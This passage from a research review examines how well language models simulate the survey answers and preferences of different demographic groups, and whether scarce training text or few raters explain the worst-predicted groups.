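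Random inconsistency in people's answers lowers the human figure somewhat but doesn't explain the gap. Participants' answers correlated at about 0.76 with the answers they gave two weeks later. If that correlation holds for both attitudes and ideology, correcting for the inconsistency would raise the human figure from 0.26 to only about 0.34.

The answers a model gives without a profile are therefore a poor guide to whose answers it will mispredict when given one. The group they most resemble also varies by subject. In OpinionQA, the answers of two of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closest to liberals' overall but to conservatives' on religion.

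### Whether interviews and longer profiles narrow the gaps

Park and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint that agents built from interviews had smaller accuracy gaps between racial and ideological groups than agents given demographics, according to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Park explained in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so models rely less on generalisations about race.

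The revised study, which replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, only partly supports this. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups on the General Social Survey. The last column gives the corresponding gaps in self-consistency.

| Attribute | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
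| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 | Not stated |

With both kinds of information, the gaps by politics, education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups answered. The remaining differences may therefore come largely from people's own inconsistency, although the groups predicted worst are not necessarily the least consistent.

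Most of the improvement on politics seems to have come from the survey answers. Survey answers alone reduced the ideological gap to 4.5 points, while interviews alone left it at 6.9, which was not significantly different from the gap with demographics. Interviews alone significantly widened the racial gap, from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

Interviews improved predictions for every racial group, although they widened the accuracy gap between groups from 1.8 to 3.6 points. Average accuracy was 60.4% with demographics and 69.4% with interviews. Given those gaps, no group's accuracy could have been above 62.2% with demographics or below 65.8% with interviews. Every group therefore gained at least 3.6 points, but some gained more than others. By the same reasoning, the combined profile must have raised accuracy by at least 5.8 points for every religious attendance group, although it also widened the gap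 between them.

Richer profiles also made the simulations less stereotyped. Park and colleagues compared each simulation's answers with the real person's and with those of a simulation given only age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from a short self-written paragraph agreed with the demographic version more often than with the person, by 15.6 points. Those built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, about 60% of the way to the figure for real people. A simulation of a conservative who favours regulation would still tend to look too conservative, but by a smaller margin.

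In economic games with real money, the simulations' choices remained too close to those of a perfectly rational player who maximises earnings, and this error did not shrink at all. Interviews and survey answers also did not improve predictions of individuals' choices.

This helps explain why longer profiles helped so much in one study and so little in the other. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from interviews that covered politics, family and work, and from other answers to the same survey, with the target questions removed. By their count, the interviews contained the answer to about 10% of the questions and some basis for inferring it for another 40%. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the earlier questions had not covered, much as the games did. The studies also used different models and measures, so the profiles' relevance is probably not the only reason.

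Zhang and Ma tested relevance more directly by varying the information twins received before predicting people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Twins given only the most relevant earlier answers predicted nearly as well as those given the full record, and occasionally better, while twins given only demographics did much worse. Length also seems to matter less than relevance for interviews. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

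Adding a short life story (a narrative backstory) to the profile would be cheaper than a two-hour interview. In the closest test, predictions based on a self-written paragraph were no more accurate than those based on demographics alone, and the racial gap did not change significantly. No study appears to have reported accuracy by group for backstories that a model invents to fit a person's demographics. Such backstories are unlikely to improve predictions for people who are unusual for their group, because they add no information about those people.

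Interviews may also help less when the task is to judge a product. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they worked, built a simulation of each one, and compared the workers' evaluations of new AI product ideas with the simulations' evaluations. The simulations matched the overall spread of opinions but not the opinions of the individual people they represented. Judging product ideas is closer to choosing between chatbot replies than answering a social survey is, but no study appears to have tested whether interviews reduce the gaps between groups when the task is to choose between replies.

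## Whether the worst-predicted users are missing from the training data

Models may predict some people badly because those people contributed little to the training data. This could explain the low accuracy for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, and perhaps the poor match with older and very religious Americans. The idea combines two hypotheses, one about text and one about preferences, which enter training at different stages.

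The text-scarcity hypothesis is that judges are less accurate for groups who wrote little of the pretraining text, after allowing for differences in topic, agreement and self-consistency. If it is right, the accuracy gap should already exist in the base model, and judges should predict the same groups poorly on most topics. Their predictions for those groups should resemble the answers of better-represented people, and training on more of the groups' own text should improve accuracy.

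The rater-scarcity hypothesis is that judges are less accurate for groups with few members among the raters whose preferences were used to tune the model. If this is right, the accuracy gap between groups should appear or widen during preference tuning, and using a different pool of raters should change which groups the judges predict badly.

Text about a group also differs from text written by its members. A model could be trained on a lot of text about Iraqis, most of it by foreign journalists, and learn little about what Iraqis think.

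A group can also be outvoted even when its share of the raters matches its share of the users. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of a chatbot's users and a fifth of its raters, and that 70% of the majority's raters prefer reply A while 90% of the minority's prefer reply B. Overall, 58% of choices favour A, so a standard reward model learns to score A higher. The minority would have to supply more than a third of the raters to change the result.

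### Who wrote the text

The best public information about pretraining text concerns language. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. The English share had barely changed in a year. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages is a common source of pretraining text, began a project in December 2024 to address the overrepresentation of English in its archive by asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

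Many languages hardly appear in that archive. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because the list has speaker estimates for only seven of the languages.

A text's language is weak evidence of who wrote it. Indians, Nigerians and Americans all write in English, and a web crawl does not record a writer's age, race, religion or education. There seems to be no public estimate, for instance, of how much pretraining text people over 65 wrote. Developers also filter and reweight what they collect, so a language's share of the web can differ from its share of a model's training data. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined chat models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose developers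 had not released the pretraining data.

### Who supplied the preferences

Developers choose their raters, so raters are much easier for them to describe than the people who wrote the text on the web. In 2022, OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and the OpinionQA study noted that few were older people. Ryan and colleagues found that most human preference datasets published in the next two years gave no demographic breakdown of their raters.

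Newer research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment are more open and record who their raters are. But publishing a dataset does not show which commercial models were trained on it, and no comparable description of the raters behind the leading commercial models appears to be public.

For many models, the question of who the raters were has no simple answer. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, three learned from preferences that GPT-4 supplied:

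| Chat model | Source of preferences | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | People | Private |
| Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 | Public |
| Starling | GPT-4 | Public |
| Zephyr | GPT-4 | Public |

The only model tuned on human preferences is therefore the one whose preference data outsiders can't inspect. Human raters could have influenced the other three only indirectly, through what GPT-4 had learned from its own raters.

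### What tuning did to dialects, languages and opinions

Ryan and colleagues compared these chat models with their base models and, where available, with the instruction-tuned versions in between. Their tests measured comprehension and default opinions. None of the tests gave the model a description of a person, so they did not measure the accuracy of a persona-conditioned judge.

For dialects, one study used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. One player gave hints, and the model had to name the secret word from the transcript. The study included only games in which the human partner had guessed the word. The base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of roughly one point between dialects. Instruction tuning that turned Mistral into OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian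 English and 20.3 for Indian English. The largest gap between dialects after tuning was 17.1 points.

This is weak evidence for a cause in the later stages of training, because the base models were so bad at the game that there was little room for a gap. Instruction tuning may have taught the models to play, and so exposed a difference in how well pretraining had covered each dialect. Preference tuning changed the results much less than instruction tuning did, which gives the rater-scarcity hypothesis little support here.

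Results in languages other than English were better than their share of the data would suggest. Tülu was meant to be an English model, but about 13% of its instruction data was in other languages, apparently by accident. Reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested, including five (Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu) that each had fewer than 3,800 examples out of about 1.3 million. Results on a second test, in which models had to find the answer to a question in a passage, fit better with the idea that scarce data hurts performance. Every chat model got worse at this test in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu's instruction data and none in Zephyr's.

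The third test used 245 questions from international surveys to measure how closely each model's default answers matched those of people in seven countries. The table shows how many points closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries, on a 100-point similarity scale.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
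| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

All the base models were closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while all the chat models were closer to Americans. The relative match with Germany, Brazil and Australia barely changed. Three of the four chat models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a shortage of Nigerian or Jordanian raters can't have directly caused the shift in those three.

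Ryan and colleagues also examined Starling's reward model. They had it score answers naming each of 181 countries to 554 Reddit questions about countries, such as which country has the best flag. For the 21 countries that also appeared in opinion polls, its ranking correlated with Americans' opinions at 0.93 in 2017 and 0.85 in 2023. Yet the chat model tuned with the reward model kept a ranking close to those of its base model, Mistral, and other models built on Mistral, rather than adopting the reward model's.

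Preference tuning seems to have had little effect on the model's opinions about subjects missing from its prompts, which stayed as they were after pretraining. If so, a biased pool of raters would matter most for the kinds of questions they rated. Further preference tuning, with either human or AI labels, also did not consistently improve the simulation of 59 countries.

### Whether more text about a place means better predictions

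*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of text scarcity. The study gave 35 base models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, descriptions of demographic groups from 17 countries and territories and had them predict each group's answers to the World Values Survey. Base models suit this test because they have not undergone preference tuning.

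The researchers then counted mentions of ten large cities per country in a sample of one billion tokens (words or parts of words) from DCLM, a public web corpus. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times and cities in Myanmar 761 times. The counts correlated at 0.8 with a measure of fit for each country.

That measure was how closely models' success at simulating a country tracked their general ability, as shown by standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. General ability accounted for 60% of the variation between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The correlation therefore shows that general ability is a more reliable guide to how well a model simulates a place when the web mentions that place often. It doesn't show that models simulate those places more accurately, because models could simulate a place well even if their success there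 had little to do with general ability.

Accuracy fits the hypothesis at the extremes. Ziems and colleagues measured error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows as predictions get worse. The lowest average error any model achieved for each country ranged from 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar across the 17 countries. But the researchers did not correlate the errors with the city counts, and the error was lower for India than for Canada even though India had fewer than half as many mentions.

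City names are also a crude measure. In these counts Libya ranks slightly above South Korea, and Tunisia ranks above Pakistan, which has about twenty times Tunisia's population. Some names are ambiguous. Tripoli, for example, is also a city in Lebanon. The published list covers only eight countries, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.2 to 0.96.

Ziems and colleagues also tested 85 small models that earlier research had trained on DCLM with different amounts of computing power. Predictions improved steadily with more computing power, even for Myanmar. They estimate that about 83 times as much would nearly eliminate the remaining error for Myanmar, although this assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest model tested. If the estimate is roughly right, scarce data slows learning about Myanmar but doesn't prevent it.

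Other studies use national statistics in place of training data. In one, models predicted respondents' estimates of how many people would pay to fight climate change, and made smaller errors for richer countries with more internet users. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to unequal training data. But the models had also received a list of facts about each country, including its average age, income and people's own willingness to pay. When the researchers attached the wrong country's name to those facts, the average error changed by less than one percentage point. Knowledge tied to a country's name apparently contributed little, so a lack of it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

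The models may instead have applied a general rule that works better in rich countries, such as one about how strongly people's own willingness predicts what they expect of others. They could have learned that rule from text written mainly in rich countries, which would be a less direct effect of scarcity. The changes for a few countries could also be larger than the average.

Prompting in English is not the whole explanation either. IT Brief Australia reports that Mohammad Atari's team repeated an earlier comparison of models' answers with those of different cultures, using newer models and questions in Spanish. The models' answers were still closest to those of Western populations.

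### Rival explanations and how to test them

Of the alternative explanations, stereotyping is the easiest to distinguish from a shortage of training text, because it produces the opposite error. If a model has seen little text about a group, it should predict roughly the same answers for that group as for everyone else, making the predicted difference between groups too small. A model that has learned stereotypes should make the difference too large. Dividing the predicted difference by the real one shows which error occurred. The first four rows of the table give this ratio for results described earlier, and the last row comes from a study of "machine bias" described below.

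| Comparison | What the model predicted | Predicted difference ÷ real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Democrats and Republicans, GPT-6.1-Sol | Survey answers | 2.2 |
| Digital twins of liberals and conservatives | Support for price regulation | 2.2 |
| Black raters and the average rater | Offensiveness of comments | 1.5 |
| People in 64 countries | Life satisfaction | About 0.3 or less |
| Demographic groups in five countries, Mixtral | Happiness | 0.29 |

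The studies measured differences in different ways, so only whether a ratio is above or below 1 matters. The exaggerated differences involve American politics and race. A great deal has been written about both, so a lack of text is a poor explanation for these errors, and more text of the same sort might make them worse. The predicted national differences in life satisfaction are too small, as we would expect if text were scarce.

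Greater disagreement within a group can also lower accuracy. Comparing groups on questions where their members disagree to the same degree would test this, but no study of persona-conditioned judges seems to have done so systematically. Disagreement does not explain the model's error on trust in family in Iraq, where it missed a near-consensus.

To find out whether some respondents are less consistent than others, researchers have to question the same people twice, as Park and colleagues did in the United States. When the profile contained only demographics, the accuracy gap between education groups was about twice the gap in their self-consistency. Inconsistency could therefore explain perhaps half of the accuracy gap, provided that the least consistent group was also the worst predicted. The studies of poorer countries did not question people twice, so nobody can make the same calculation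 for Iraq or Myanmar.

Uninformative profiles are harder to distinguish from scarce training data as a cause of poor predictions. If a profile reveals less about some people than others, adding information should narrow the gap in accuracy, and it often does. When Jian and colleagues added a group's answers to related questions, the most accurate model improved more in poorer countries, and the link between national income and accuracy weakened. But in ChatGLM3-6B, the links between accuracy and national conditions grew stronger.

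Extra information about a user can compensate for either a thin profile or gaps in the model's training data, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't show which was the cause. A better test would train a conventional statistical model to predict real people's answers from the same profiles. If it shows the same accuracy gap, the profiles are less informative about that group, but if only the language model shows the gap, the cause lies in the language model.

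### Machine bias

The remaining rival explanation is that there may be no stable list of badly predicted groups. *Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) found that models' survey answers varied too little on each topic and that the direction of the error changed randomly from one topic to the next. An earlier version of its abstract, reproduced in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), adds that the bias is not easily related to any social group. It attributes most of the error to the nature of current language models and not to their training data alone. The published abstract omits this claim about the cause.

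Suppose a model gives nearly everyone the same answer to a question. The group whose own answers happen to be closest to it will look best represented, even if no group is scarce in the training data. That group might be married people on questions about happiness and students on questions about trust.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced the finding and extended it to newer models, including Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6 Terra. They used the same four survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, with up to 687 demographic groups from five countries. They also tested a rule that gives every group the average of all the groups' real answers. It matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 tests, though it does require knowing the real average.

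Da Silva and colleagues' main addition was to check whether the predicted differences fell between the right groups. For example, suppose 80% of students, 78% of workers and 60% of retired people say they are happy. A model that predicts 80%, 60% and 78% for these groups has the right average and the right amount of variation, but has swapped workers and retired people. To detect such errors, they measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the predictions, then correlated the two sets of distances. The median correlation was 0.06, where 1 means that the same pairs of groups are relatively close or far apart in both. Even when models produced more variation than the survey, the differences nearly always fell between the wrong groups.

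In the same study, the researchers trained six of the models further on paraphrased survey questions, with answers based on German or Mexican results. Training on the Mexican answers moved the models' average answer slightly closer to the Mexican average. But a combined score for accuracy, amount of variation and placement of variation improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons within each country. The training data was small and narrow, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from large amounts of ordinary text. Further pretraining on a language's text has also produced only small and uneven gains.

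To decide between machine bias and scarcity in the training data, researchers can rank groups by accuracy on one topic or with one model and check whether the ranking holds on another. The ranking often changes for demographic groups within a country. Different models matched different age groups best when judging sexism, and White Americans were the best-matched group on text ratings but the worst-matched on one set of survey questions.

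The ranking of countries seems more stable. In the 59-country study, the main conclusions held when Jian and colleagues left out each topic in turn. The study of life satisfaction is a partial exception, because the country that was hardest to predict varied by model. Machine bias therefore seems to explain many gaps within countries better than it explains the gaps between rich and poor countries.

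### Which groups are both badly predicted and scarce

The table summarizes the evidence for the main groups. "Predicted badly" refers to results from different tasks, and very little of the evidence involves choices between chatbot replies.

| Group | Predicted badly? | Scarce in pretraining text? | Scarce among preference raters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq | Yes, on survey answers | Probably | Probably for InstructGPT, otherwise unknown |
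| People in Myanmar | Yes, on survey answers | Yes, judging by city names | Unknown |
| Mexicans | In some studies | Unknown, though Spanish is common online | Unknown |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | Yes, as simulated customers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Black Americans | Often on text ratings, less so on survey answers | Unknown | Unknown |
| People aged 65 or over | In some studies | Unknown | Yes for InstructGPT, otherwise unknown |
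| Americans who often attend religious services | In some studies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Women | Rarely, but a profile can make predictions worse | Unlikely | Unknown |
| People with graduate degrees | Rarely, but a profile can make predictions worse | Unlikely | Unknown |
| People with a high-school education or less | In some studies, but a profile can help | Unknown | Unknown |
| People who often dissent or answer "neutral" | Yes, on chatbot replies | Unknown | Unknown |

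The hypothesis looks strongest for Myanmar and the Middle East, where several kinds of indirect evidence support it. For most other groups, nobody outside the developers can test it, because the last two columns of the table are largely empty.

Differences by education and gender don't fit the missing-data explanation well. When instruction-tuned judges predicted ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, adding a profile made them less accurate for women and people with graduate degrees, but more accurate for people with a high-school education or less. Women are half the population, and people with graduate degrees probably write more than their share of published text. If scarcity in the training data were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen for people with less education instead.

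Adding a profile can make predictions for a group less accurate without making that group the worst predicted, and the gain for less educated people depended on the wording of the prompt. The judges already tended to overestimate offence, which explains the losses better than a scarcity of training data does. Gender also mattered little in the newer survey tests by da Silva and colleagues, where the combined score differed by 0.054 on average between men and women, compared with 0.287 between the best- and worst-simulated age groups.

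Text scarcity also doesn't easily explain the results for Mexico. Spanish is the second most common language on the web, yet two general reward models predicted the choices of Mexican PRISM participants little better than chance. Mexico was the hardest of the seven countries to predict, which we would not expect from Spanish's share of web text. The sample was small and the conversations were almost all in English, so this is weak evidence against text scarcity.

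People who often answer "neutral" may be missing from the data in a different sense, because preference tuning usually leaves out comparisons in which the rater saw no difference between the two replies. A developer could recruit many of these people and still train a model that rarely predicts a "neutral" answer.
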